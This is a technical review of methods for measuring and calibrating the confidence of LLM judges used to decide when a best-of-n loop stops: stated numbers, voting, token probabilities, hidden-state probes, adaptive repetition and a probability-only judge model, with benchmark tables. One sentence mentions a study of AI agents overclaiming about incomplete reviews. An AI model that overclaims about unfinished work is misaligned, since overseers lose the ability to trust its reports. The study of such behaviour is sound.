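Real judges behave much like this. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked GPT-4o which of two answers was better and measured the standard deviation of its verdict distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.065 when GPT-4o answered directly and 0.002 when it explained itself first. Leaving out the explanation restores the spread, and in these experiments it often improved accuracy on grading tasks. On a long proof or a program, however, a judge that can't reason first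 will probably miss more errors.

Qi and colleagues at the job site Indeed had GPT-4.1-mini write an analysis and a verdict in a fixed data format. On public benchmarks, at least 99.4% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999. The probabilities distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones about as well as guessing on two benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.51, and worse than guessing on a third, with an AUROC of 0.37. They did better on Indeed's own checks of generated text, where AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.995, and they beat the model's stated confidence on three of the four checks that compared the two. Because the results vary by task, a developer has to test the probabilities on the task at hand.

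VERDI, a method proposed by Qi and colleagues, estimates confidence from the judge's analysis instead. The judge splits a text into claims and checks each against a source document. A logistic regression then predicts whether the verdict is right, using features such as the share of steps that agree with the verdict and the share of quotations that occur in the source. VERDI needs labelled verdicts for training but no extra calls to the judge. On the same three benchmarks, it reached AUROCs of 0.72, 0.74 and 0.91. It is less suited to mathematical answers, which usually have no source to check against.

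### Counting repeated verdicts

A developer can also run the judge several times on the same candidate, with some randomness in the sampling, and use the share of runs that accept it as the judge's confidence. This needs only text output, though some APIs don't let the developer control the randomness. Ten runs take ten times as much compute as one, but the system can do fewer by stopping once the verdicts clearly agree.

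Because each run produces a new analysis, the share of acceptances estimates the average over analyses, which is 0.7 in the example above. The estimate is noisy with ten runs. A candidate that the judge accepts in 70% of runs has about a 15% chance of being accepted at least nine times and so passing a threshold of 0.9.

Running the judge more times reduces the noise but can't correct a mistake that it makes every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three confidence signals for GPT-4.1-mini's own answers to 50 questions from GPQA. Agreement among repeated answers had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, stated confidence 0.21 and token probability 0.19. With so few questions, the differences could easily be due to chance, and none of the signals was reliable enough to use alone in deciding when to withhold an answer.

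### Overconfident judges on JudgeBench

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) compared these three methods on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. Fourteen models chose the answer they judged better and stated a confidence. In a second setting, each model judged every pair ten times, and Tian and colleagues used the majority's share of the votes as the confidence. For eight of the models, they also read the probability of the chosen token.

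The table gives accuracy and then ECE for a selection of the judges, both in percent.

| Judge | Stated number | Ten verdicts | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9 / 12.1 | 85.4 / 7.2 | 78.3 / 6.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.4 / 11.8 | 78.9 / 13.0 | – |
| o3-mini | 74.3 / 16.0 | 76.0 / 18.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3 / 18.0 | 64.3 / 34.5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 / 26.4 | 63.1 / 34.9 | 63.4 / 34.5 |
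| GPT-4o | 49.7 / 39.3 | 49.7 / 47.1 | 50.9 / 45.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0 / 47.4 | 42.9 / 54.3 | 43.4 / 53.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3 / 74.2 | 19.4 / 68.9 | 23.4 / 64.6 |

Less accurate judges generally had larger calibration errors, because their confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell. Voting didn't fix this, and for nine of the fourteen models it gave a larger ECE than the judge's stated confidence did. Claude Sonnet 4 chose wrongly on 35.7% of the pairs, and its Brier score with voting was 0.340. A judge with that error rate and a confidence of 1 in every verdict would score 0.357, so its ten votes must have been unanimous on almost every pair.

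The order of the prompt probably explains part of this. For the repeated verdicts, the prompt put the choice before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand just draws ten times from the same token distribution. Voting and token probability gave similar results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before each verdict, which gives its votes a chance to differ, and both its accuracy and its calibration were better with voting. Its token probability was also well calibrated, so reasoning doesn't always push the verdict's probability to an extreme.

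The very low accuracies are somewhat suspect. Guessing would get 50% on a choice between two answers, but Mistral-Nemo got 20%. With voting, the judge's confidence is the majority's share, which can't be less than half, so a judge with 20% accuracy has an ECE of at least 30 points. Tian and colleagues don't explain these scores. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found in *Calibrating LLM Judges* that even a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 55% on a larger version of the benchmark. The figures for the stronger judges are probably a better guide to how overconfident a usable judge is.

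Besides ECE and the Brier score, the study reports ECE with equally filled bins, the largest gap in any bin, and the negative log likelihood, which penalises confident errors heavily. On the Brier score, the most informative of these measures, only the stated confidence of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did better than a forecaster who ignores the individual case and always gives the judge's average accuracy. The other twelve models' raw stated confidence did worse than that forecaster, though rescaling might have brought some of them above it.

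Most of the overconfidence is at the top of the scale, where many judges put most of their verdicts. GPT-4.1 placed only 1% of its verdicts within 5 points of either end of the scale, and all of those were right. It placed 38% within 10 points, with 83% accuracy, and 74% within 15 points, with 69% accuracy. These figures include very low confidences, but a judge choosing between two answers has little reason to state one. Lowering the threshold from 95 to 85 would mean accepting most of this judge's verdicts instead of almost none, and nearly a third of the accepted verdicts would be wrong.

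Tian and colleagues condense such figures into a measure they call the TH-Score:

$$\text{TH} = \left(e^{\,\text{acc} - 0.5} - 1\right) \times \text{percentage},$$

where acc is the accuracy of the verdicts near the ends of the scale, normally within 10 points, and the percentage is their share of all verdicts. The score is positive if those verdicts beat a coin flip, and it grows with their number. (The published scores are about half of what the formula gives, and two of the paper's tables swap the scores of some models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.) This is closer than ECE to what a stopping rule needs, because it ignores the middle of the scale. But the accuracy and the share are more useful separately, since a developer who wants 95% precision can't tell from the combined score whether a judge offers it. The formula also penalises wrong verdicts with a confidence near zero, which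 are just what a calibrated judge should produce.

The paper's remedy for overconfidence is an ensemble called LLM-as-a-Fuser. Several models judge the pair and explain their choices, and another model, the fuser, uses their judgments and the original answers to produce the final verdict and confidence. With Qwen3 as the fuser, accuracy was 86.3% and ECE 6.4%, compared with 80.0% and 10.8% for a simple majority vote. Qwen3 overruled the majority correctly on 34 pairs and wrongly on 12. GPT-4o overruled it correctly on 6 and wrongly on 112, which left it no more accurate than when it judged alone. DeepSeek-R1, a good judge by itself, fell from 76.9% accuracy alone to 68.6% as a fuser. A developer would have to test the fuser as carefully as any other judge and pay to run the whole ensemble on every candidate, a large expense for a loop meant to save money.

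A stopping loop also can't use these confidences directly, because they come from comparing two answers. In every JudgeBench pair, one answer is correct, so the better answer is the correct one. In a loop, both candidates may be wrong, and then high confidence that one is better is no reason to stop.

### Linear probes on the judge's hidden states

The fourth method bypasses the judge's text. At every layer, a language model represents each token as a vector of thousands of numbers, its hidden state. Radharapu and colleagues take this vector for the last token, from a layer near the middle of the judge, and feed it to a linear probe, a weighted sum that gives one number:

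$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training. They cut off values below 0 or above 1 and use the result as the probability that the verdict is right. The judge itself stays unchanged.

To train the probe, they ran each judge on 4,000 pairs of answers with known labels and recorded the hidden state and whether the verdict was right. Training then minimised the Brier score of the probe's predictions. If verdicts with a given hidden state are right with probability $p$, the expected loss for a prediction $\hat{y}$ is

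$$p(1-\hat{y})^2 + (1-p)\hat{y}^2 = (\hat{y}-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $\hat{y} = p$. The loss therefore rewards honest probabilities. The prompt also told the judge to voice any doubts in its reasoning, so that the probe could pick up on hedging in the text as well as on signals that never reach the page.

Half of the training pairs were objective, with one correct and one incorrect answer to a question about mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming or instruction following. The other half were subjective and recorded which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred. For the subjective pairs, a verdict counts as right if it matches the person's choice, so the probe predicts agreement with people rather than truth. Radharapu and colleagues tested eight judges on the remaining pairs from the same collection, PPE, and on two benchmarks not used to train the probe,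 JudgeBench and RewardBench. The table gives the ECE for two of the judges.

| Test data | Judge | Stated number | Majority of ten verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, objective | Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| PPE, objective | Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| PPE, subjective | Llama 70B | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| PPE, subjective | Qwen 32B | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
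| JudgeBench | Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | Llama 70B | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| RewardBench | Qwen 32B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

On data like its training set, the probe was clearly the best calibrated, except on subjective pairs with Qwen, where voting was slightly better. The probe needs one run of the judge and one vector multiplication, about a tenth of the computation needed for ten verdicts. Voting made the Llama judges overconfident and often made the Qwen judges underconfident, so no fixed correction to voting would suit both.

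The probe's advantage carried over to JudgeBench but not to RewardBench, where many pairs are easy. Qwen 32B is right on 94% of the RewardBench pairs, so a judge that habitually states 95 looks well calibrated there. The probe was too cautious on RewardBench. With an ECE of 0.106, its average confidence could have been as low as 83%. A stopping loop that used a probe like this with a threshold of 0.9 would reject many correct answers and draw unnecessary samples, which is usually better than accepting wrong answers. At high thresholds, the probe accepted fewer verdicts than stated confidence did, but the ones it accepted were more accurate.

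The probe didn't have the lowest ECE for every judge. For GPT-OSS-20B, a model that passes each token through only a few of its many specialised subnetworks, voting had a lower ECE than the probe on both the objective pairs (0.103 against 0.119) and JudgeBench (0.100 against 0.126).

The probe also improved discrimination much less than calibration. On JudgeBench, its AUROC for Llama 70B was 0.581, compared with 0.580 for the stated number. For Qwen 32B, the figures were 0.712 and 0.692. The probe mostly corrects the level of confidence and ranks the verdicts about as well as the stated numbers do. It was also trained on 4,000 labelled examples, while the stated numbers and the votes were not adjusted. A simple rescaling fitted to the same labels might have closed much of the calibration gap, but no rescaling can make a judge with an AUROC of 0.58 very useful for deciding which answers to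 accept.

A probe requires a set of labelled verdicts and access to the judge's hidden states, which in practice means a model that the developer runs. Fine-tuning the judge may change the hidden states enough that the probe needs retraining. Good calibration on one kind of task also does not guarantee good calibration on another, because a judge can keep its ranking of answers while its probabilities become unusable, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*.

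### Stated confidence in newer models

Most of the judges in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes models up to early 2026. It measures models' confidence in their own answers, so it is only indirect evidence about judges, but the way of asking is the same. Fifteen models answered 200 private multiple-choice questions three times and stated a probability that each answer was correct. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

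| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

The best models did about as well as the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question and scored 0.105. A forecaster who always gave Opus 4.6's average accuracy would score 0.182, so the model's stated confidence contained a good deal of information. Five of the fifteen models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. The test somewhat favors models that state low confidence when guessing, because half of the questions ask for obscure words or unknowable facts. A judge has to notice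 subtle errors in plausible solutions, which is harder.

Smaller models within a family were consistently worse, and the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among the newest. This matters for stopping because the judge runs after every draw, which makes a small model attractive. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121.

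### Which signals are fine enough for a threshold

A threshold can only separate verdicts that have different confidences. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, measured how much this limits the choice of threshold. They had Qwen3-32B classify texts from four datasets. On SST-2, where the model labels film-review sentences as positive or negative, it stated only eight different confidences, and it stated exactly 95 for more than half of the sentences.

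Suppose a developer wants at least 98% accuracy on the SST-2 labels that the system keeps. One threshold rejected 23.6% of the labels and gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next threshold rejected 39.7%, because no stated confidence fell between the two.

If the API returns token probabilities, the developer can use them to compute a finer-grained confidence score. Merdjanovska and colleagues average over all the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the model writes "95", with a probability of 0.6 for 9 and 0.4 for 8 as the first digit, and 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0 as the second. The refined confidence is $0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 80 + 0.8 \times 5 = 90$. This calculation approximates the two digits as independent. On SST-2, the method gave 630 distinct values, and the developer could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels.

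The table compares the methods across the four datasets. Cost is relative to a call that returns only the label.

| Signal | Share of cases on the five commonest values | AUROC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the label | 0% | 0.623 | 1.0 |
| Stated number | 92% | 0.661 | 1.7 |
| Stated number, weighted by digit probabilities | 1% | 0.670 | 1.7 |
| Agreement among four answers | 100% | 0.573 | 4.0 |
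| Average of four stated numbers | 45% | 0.678 | 6.8 |

Token probabilities and linear probes give a continuous signal, while stated numbers and votes come in steps. Ten yes-or-no verdicts allow at most eleven levels of acceptance, and only two if the verdicts are always unanimous. But a finer signal isn't necessarily more informative. The label's token probability took many more values than the stated number but separated right labels from wrong ones less well, and a threshold of 0.9 can't distinguish between probabilities that all lie above 0.999.

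Some newer models use more of the scale. In ConfidenceBench, Opus 4.6 spread its confidence over the whole range, and its accuracy rose with its confidence, whereas nearly all of Flash-Lite's numbers were either close to 25 or above 80. Hsiao's warning against overconfidence also made the judges' numbers more spread out. Before setting a threshold on a stated number, a developer should check which values the judge uses, because different thresholds can have the same effect, as 0.91 and 0.94 do for a judge like Qwen3-32B on SST-2.

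## Repeating the same judgment until the verdict is stable

When the judge's confidence is the share of its verdicts that agree, a stopping rule can also limit how many times the system asks the judge about one candidate or pair of candidates. Ideally, the system stops asking once further verdicts would not change the result.

### Why one verdict may not be enough

Random sampling makes verdicts vary from run to run. The two small judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* compared each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. About half of the pairs were unstable, with an average of 23.6%, compared with 2.9% for the rest. Eleven votes were enough to match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time on average, but on the unstable pairs 15 votes matched it only 90% of the time.

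Newer judges can be much steadier. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged how honestly AI agents had described 774 incomplete reviews. It gave the same verdict in all eight runs for 91.1% of them.

The verdict also depends on the order of the options and the wording of the prompt. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the strong judge MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar, a set of paired answers to instructions, when the two answers swapped places.

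Removing the randomness of sampling by setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B with 48 wordings of the same request. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the chance that two identical calls disagree from 35% to 0.6%, but it increased the disagreement due to wording from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points. A developer who only repeats the same prompt would see a stable judge and miss its increased dependence on the wording.

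A majority vote over five judge calls is settled once one side has three votes, so stopping there never changes the verdict. If a judge gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, stopping early takes 3.3 calls on average.

### Stopping as soon as one option leads

*Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, a 2025 study at Spotify by Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues, used three unnamed language models as judges, at a temperature of 0.1. They were asked to choose the more relevant of two documents for a search query (1,449 pairs) or the answer that users had preferred (3,419 pairs from four datasets). The study compared the results with the majority of 24 verdicts on each pair, 12 in each order of the two items.

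Position bias varied from pair to pair. On one dataset, a judge favoured the first answer on 30% of the pairs and the last answer on 33%. These biases nearly cancel out on average, so a single correction for the whole dataset would have removed almost none of the bias.

The stopping rule relies on the finding that, for nearly every pair, the judge gave the same verdict all 12 times in at least one of the two orders. The exceptions were 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the judge and dataset. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that the verdict is stable when the judge's position bias favors the answer it rates higher, and can vary when the bias favors the other answer.

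The rule works as follows:

1. Ask the judge once in each order.
2. Add the two verdicts to the running count.
3. If one option leads, stop and return it.
4. If the count is level, go back to step 1. After 12 rounds, declare a tie.

Suppose the judge always picks answer A when A comes first. When B comes first, it picks B in the first two rounds and A in the third. The count is 1–1, then 2–2, then 4–2, and the rule stops after six calls. If the judge keeps picking A when A comes first, A gains at least one vote per round and B at most one, so A's lead can't shrink. The rule can return the wrong majority only on the rare pairs for which neither order gives a stable verdict.

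The confidence-based version aims to detect lasting ties sooner. Let $g$ be the difference between the two options' shares of the votes. In 12 rounds, the less popular option gets about $12(1-g)$ of the 24 votes. A level count after $k$ rounds requires $k$ votes for each option, so one side must lead after at most $12(1-g)+1$ rounds, which is four rounds when $g = 0.75$. A linear model fitted to 10% of the pairs predicts $g$ from the confidence the judge states when it picks each option. If the count is still level at the predicted limit, the system declares a tie.

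The table gives the average number of calls per pair, compared with 24 for the full vote.

| Task | Judge | Early stopping | Confidence-based version |
|---|---|---|---|
| User preferences | LLM-1 | 3.60 | 2.69 |
| User preferences | LLM-2 | 3.33 | 2.59 |
| User preferences | LLM-3 | 9.43 | 4.71 |
| Document relevance | LLM-1 | 3.58 | 2.65 |
| Document relevance | LLM-2 | 3.11 | 2.43 |
| Document relevance | LLM-3 | 4.83 | 2.93 |

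The simple rule cut calls by 81% on average and matched the accuracy of the full vote. The confidence-based version cut them by 87% but was slightly less accurate. Both were clearly more accurate than asking once in each order, though the simple rule used more than twice as many calls. The savings were smallest for LLM-3, which had a strong bias towards the first answer. If a judge always picks whichever answer comes first, the votes split evenly and the rule uses all 24 calls.

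The 87% saving probably holds only if the developer reuses the fitted linear model on many new pairs. The paper states that its averages count 24 calls for each pair used to fit the model. If 10% of the pairs took 24 calls and the rest took at least two, the average would be at least 4.2, but five of the six reported averages are lower. If the model predicted $g$ perfectly, the limit would never cut a vote short, because one side would already lead by the time it was reached. The extra savings must therefore come from pairs whose gap the model overestimates, which probably explains the small loss of accuracy.

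### Spending calls where the scores vary

When a judge gives numerical scores, some answers get nearly the same score every time and others don't. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) divides a fixed number of judge calls among many answers to minimise the largest error in any answer's average score. The next call goes to the answer with the largest $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of answer $i$'s scores and $n_i$ is the number of calls it has had.

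Suppose two answers have score variances of 4 and 1, and the budget is ten calls. With five calls each, the variances of the two averages are 0.8 and 0.2. The rule gives eight calls to the first answer and two to the second, which brings both variances to 0.5.

This version, ROBIN, requires the true variances. The practical version, ROBIN-HOOD, first estimates the variances by making the same number of calls for every answer, then applies the rule with cautiously high estimates. Saha and colleagues tested both on 1,000 chatbot answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano rated each answer 30 times on each of four qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. The tests simulated calls by drawing from these stored ratings.

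For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness ratings, the largest error after 50,000 calls was 0.265 with ROBIN-HOOD and 0.413 with equal allocation. With equal allocation, it was still 0.291 after 100,000 calls. Across the eight combinations of judge and quality, ROBIN-HOOD with 50,000 calls did better than equal allocation with 100,000 in four and worse in the other four, so the paper's claim that ROBIN-HOOD needs about half as many calls is roughly right.

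ROBIN-HOOD is better suited to large evaluations than to a stopping loop. Its initial phase took 20,164 calls, or about 20 per answer. When this phase was roughly halved, the advantage over equal allocation had disappeared by 50,000 calls. The method also keeps refining scores when the decision is already clear. If the acceptance threshold is 8 and a candidate's scores vary between 1 and 5, ROBIN-HOOD gives that candidate many calls, although the loop could already reject it.

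*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that measures how well a model performs, rather than selecting an answer as best-of-n does. It repeats benchmark questions and stops when the credible interval, the range that probably contains the true score, is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide. In nine test settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%, and the scores changed by 0.006 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Optstop stops once the score is precise, whether it is high or low, but samples more cautiously below 1%, where a rare success may be important. A best-of-n loop has to treat high and low scores differently, because once a candidate is clearly bad, the loop stops judging it but still has to draw another.

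### Using all the votes, including ties

A majority vote treats a 5–4 result the same as a 9–0 result. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the full count instead. Their judges reason before each verdict and can declare a tie. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the votes for the two answers, the method sets the odds that the first answer is better rather than worse at

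$$\left(\frac{c_1+1}{c_2+1}\right)^{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a 9–0 result gives odds of 10 to 1 and a 5–4 result gives 6 to 5. The method learns $\beta$ from labelled pairs, along with two parameters that turn the share of tie votes into a probability of a real tie. It then returns the verdict with the smallest expected error. Naming the wrong winner counts twice as much as wrongly declaring a tie or missing one.

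Allowing ties reduced position bias. On 336 pairs of translations that people had rated as equally good, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the first position by 14.5% when it had to choose and by 3.1% when it could declare a tie. But the number of ties is hard to interpret without calibration, because the same model declared ties in 12.4%, 21.3% and 37.6% of cases with three slightly different prompts.

The table compares the accuracy of majority voting and the calibrated method when Gemini 2.5 Flash is the judge. The first three tasks are from the benchmark RewardBench 2.

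| Task | Majority of 4 | Majority of 12 | Calibrated, 4 votes | Calibrated, 12 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 45.0% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 65.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 65.0% | 63.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| Chinese–English translation | 51.5% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 60.7% |

Majority voting became less accurate on all six RewardBench 2 tasks when the number of votes rose from 4 to 12. The calibrated method improved on all six and mostly levelled off after 12 votes. On Chinese–English translation, Dadkhahi and colleagues compared the judge with each of eight human raters, using the majority of the other raters as the correct answer. The calibrated judge beat five of the raters when it used 4 votes and seven when it used 12.

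The comparison with majority voting slightly favours the calibrated method, because only that method used labelled data. Just 60 to 80 labelled pairs gave most of the benefit, but parameters fitted on translation usually worked poorly on RewardBench 2, and vice versa.

How a system handles ties can also change an experiment's conclusions. When Feng and colleagues broke 2–2 votes with a coin flip instead of abstaining, their estimate of how a lower temperature affects Qwen's accuracy shifted by 9.84 percentage points.

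### Mistakes that repetition can't remove

Suppose a wrong answer contains an error that the judge misses in 70% of its runs. With independent runs, the chance that a majority of five accepts the answer is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k} \approx 0.84.$$

With eleven votes it is 92%. Voting amplifies whatever the judge does more than half the time, so it helps with errors the judge usually catches and hurts with errors the judge usually misses.

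The average false-positive rate doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. All three judges in the table accept 30% of wrong answers in a single run.

| How the judge errs | One run | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wrong answer passes 30% of runs | 30% | 16% | 8% |
| Three in ten wrong answers pass every run, the rest never | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Three in seven wrong answers pass 70% of runs, the rest never | 30% | 36% | 40% |

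Requiring all five runs to accept reduces some of these errors. The answer that passes 70% of runs then gets through only 17% of the time. But a correct answer that passes 90% of runs gets through only 59% of the time, and a wrong answer that passes every run still gets through. Iyengar's success formula allows for repeated calls that share errors in this way.

The gains from voting are often small. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that the small model Qwen3-1.7B reached an accuracy on LLMBar of 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), a judge compared speech transcripts. Three rounds of judging raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.854 to 0.863, but five rounds did slightly worse than three.

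Stable mistakes are common even in strong models. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about finance, along with variants that, for example, reworded the question or reordered the options. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge that has to solve the problem itself could fail in the same way.

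Still, keeping only the consistent answers would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. A higher consistency threshold removed few of the remaining errors, because most of them had perfect or nearly perfect consistency.

Adding a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. On the questions that both models answered, Zhang and colleagues found 159 cases in which both were consistently wrong, while independent errors would have produced about 45 shared mistakes of any kind. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge was more accurate than the whole panel, because the other judges mostly repeated one another's errors. A developer can check for consistent errors by counting the wrong answers in a small labelled sample that the judge accepts in most of its runs. If there are many, a different kind of check is a better use of money than more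 votes.

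## Jev, a judge that returns only probabilities

Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI released in mid-September 2026, returns a probability for each permitted verdict in a single call and writes no text. This is faster than repeating a judgment to find out how a judge's verdicts are distributed. TypeSafe trained Jev with a method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), describes this method as optimising for honest probabilities. Almeida's claim that Jev can't hallucinate is true only in the sense that it can't return anything outside the permitted labels. It can still give a wrong label a high probability.

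TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, training data or exact reward, according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the first studies of such models. Outsiders know about Jev's confidence only from testing it through the API.

### What Jev returns

A request to Jev contains a "state", such as a question and a candidate answer, and one or more questions about that state. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question. For a Choice question, the developer lists the labels and Jev returns a probability for each. For a Score question, Jev returns a probability for each level of a rubric and an overall score. For a Noul question, the developer writes a statement and Jev returns the probability that it is true. A Noul question suits a stopping loop best because it can directly give the probability that the candidate answer is correct.

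TypeSafe AI recommends asking questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds, and advises developers to split up any that need extended reasoning. Extra questions about the same state barely change the response time, so one call can check several criteria.

Choice and Score answers also come with a number labelled "confidence", which is not the largest probability. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, attribute this formula to TypeSafe:

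$$c = \frac{p_{\max} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the largest probability and $K$ is the number of labels. The result is 0 when all labels are equally likely and 1 when one label has all the probability. If the largest of three probabilities is 0.6, the confidence is $(0.6 - 0.333)/0.667 = 0.4$. With two labels, the same 0.6 gives only 0.2.

The studies below all use the largest probability as the confidence, so a developer can't copy their thresholds directly into a rule that uses Jev's confidence field. A threshold of 0.9 on that field is equivalent to a largest probability of 0.95 with two labels and 0.92 with five. Brom and Weigang prove that such a conversion exists for any fixed number of labels. Laya, an open model with a similar interface, computes its confidence field from the entropy of all the probabilities. With three or more labels, that field can rank answers differently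 from the largest probability, so no such conversion exists.

Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals. In Brom and Weigang's tests, about three quarters of its answers gave one option a probability of exactly 1.00. No threshold can separate those answers from one another. Temperature scaling, the usual way to soften overconfident probabilities, doesn't help because it leaves a probability of 1 unchanged.

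Asking Jev the same question again adds little information. *Typed Decision Models* cites a test in which repeating an identical request changed 4 of 510 labels. Changing the form of the question has more effect. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) saw no changes in 96 repeated requests but four in 48 paraphrased ones. When they put the same two-way question to Jev as a Choice and as a Noul, the probabilities differed by 0.055 on average, so a threshold of 0.95 tuned on one type could easily be too strict or too lenient on the other.

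### Accuracy and cost against sixteen judges

Li and colleagues compared Jev with fourteen language models and two reward models. The tests included 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, the 350 pairs of JudgeBench, and 3,000 items from HaluEval, where the judge decides whether an answer is faithful to supplied evidence. In the last 150 items, the judge compared the final answer in a reply with a reference. For some of the judges, the table shows accuracy in percent, the fee for 1,000 judgments, and the median response time.

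| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval | Final answers | Fee | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 92.5 | 78.6 | 87.3 | 94.0 | $0.04 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1 | 64.0 | 86.1 | 84.0 | $0.39 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3 | 87.4 | 87.4 | 94.7 | $5.04 | 3.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 94.7 | $5.89 | 2.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 95.3 | $6.09 | 1.74 |
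| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 93.1 | 88.4 | 96.7 | $12.18 | 1.89 |

Jev cost 0.36% as much as GPT-6. On three of the four tests, it scored within three points of GPT-6 (run at low reasoning effort), but on JudgeBench it scored 14.5 points lower.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of judgment required. Jev does about as well as GPT-6 when the verdict is apparent from the text, as when an answer contradicts the evidence beside it or a chatbot refuses a harmful request, but it does worse when it has to work something out. Across all the benchmarks, it trailed GPT-6 by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. Both judges were nearly perfect on RewardBench's code-repair pairs, whose bugs are visible in the text. On JudgeBench's programming problems, where the judge has to trace what the program does, Jev trailed by 21 points.

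### How confidence relates to accuracy

A judge with low accuracy can still be useful in a stopping loop if its confidence is low when it is wrong. Li and colleagues grouped the 4,850 items from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval by Jev's confidence. For the pairs, they ran Jev once in each order and averaged the probabilities. The figures in the two middle rows are derived from the totals they report.

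| Jev's confidence | Items | Jev correct | GPT-6 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 214 | 55% | 70% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 892 | 71% | 76% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 1,412 | 90% | 89% |
| 1 | 2,332 | 98% | 98% |

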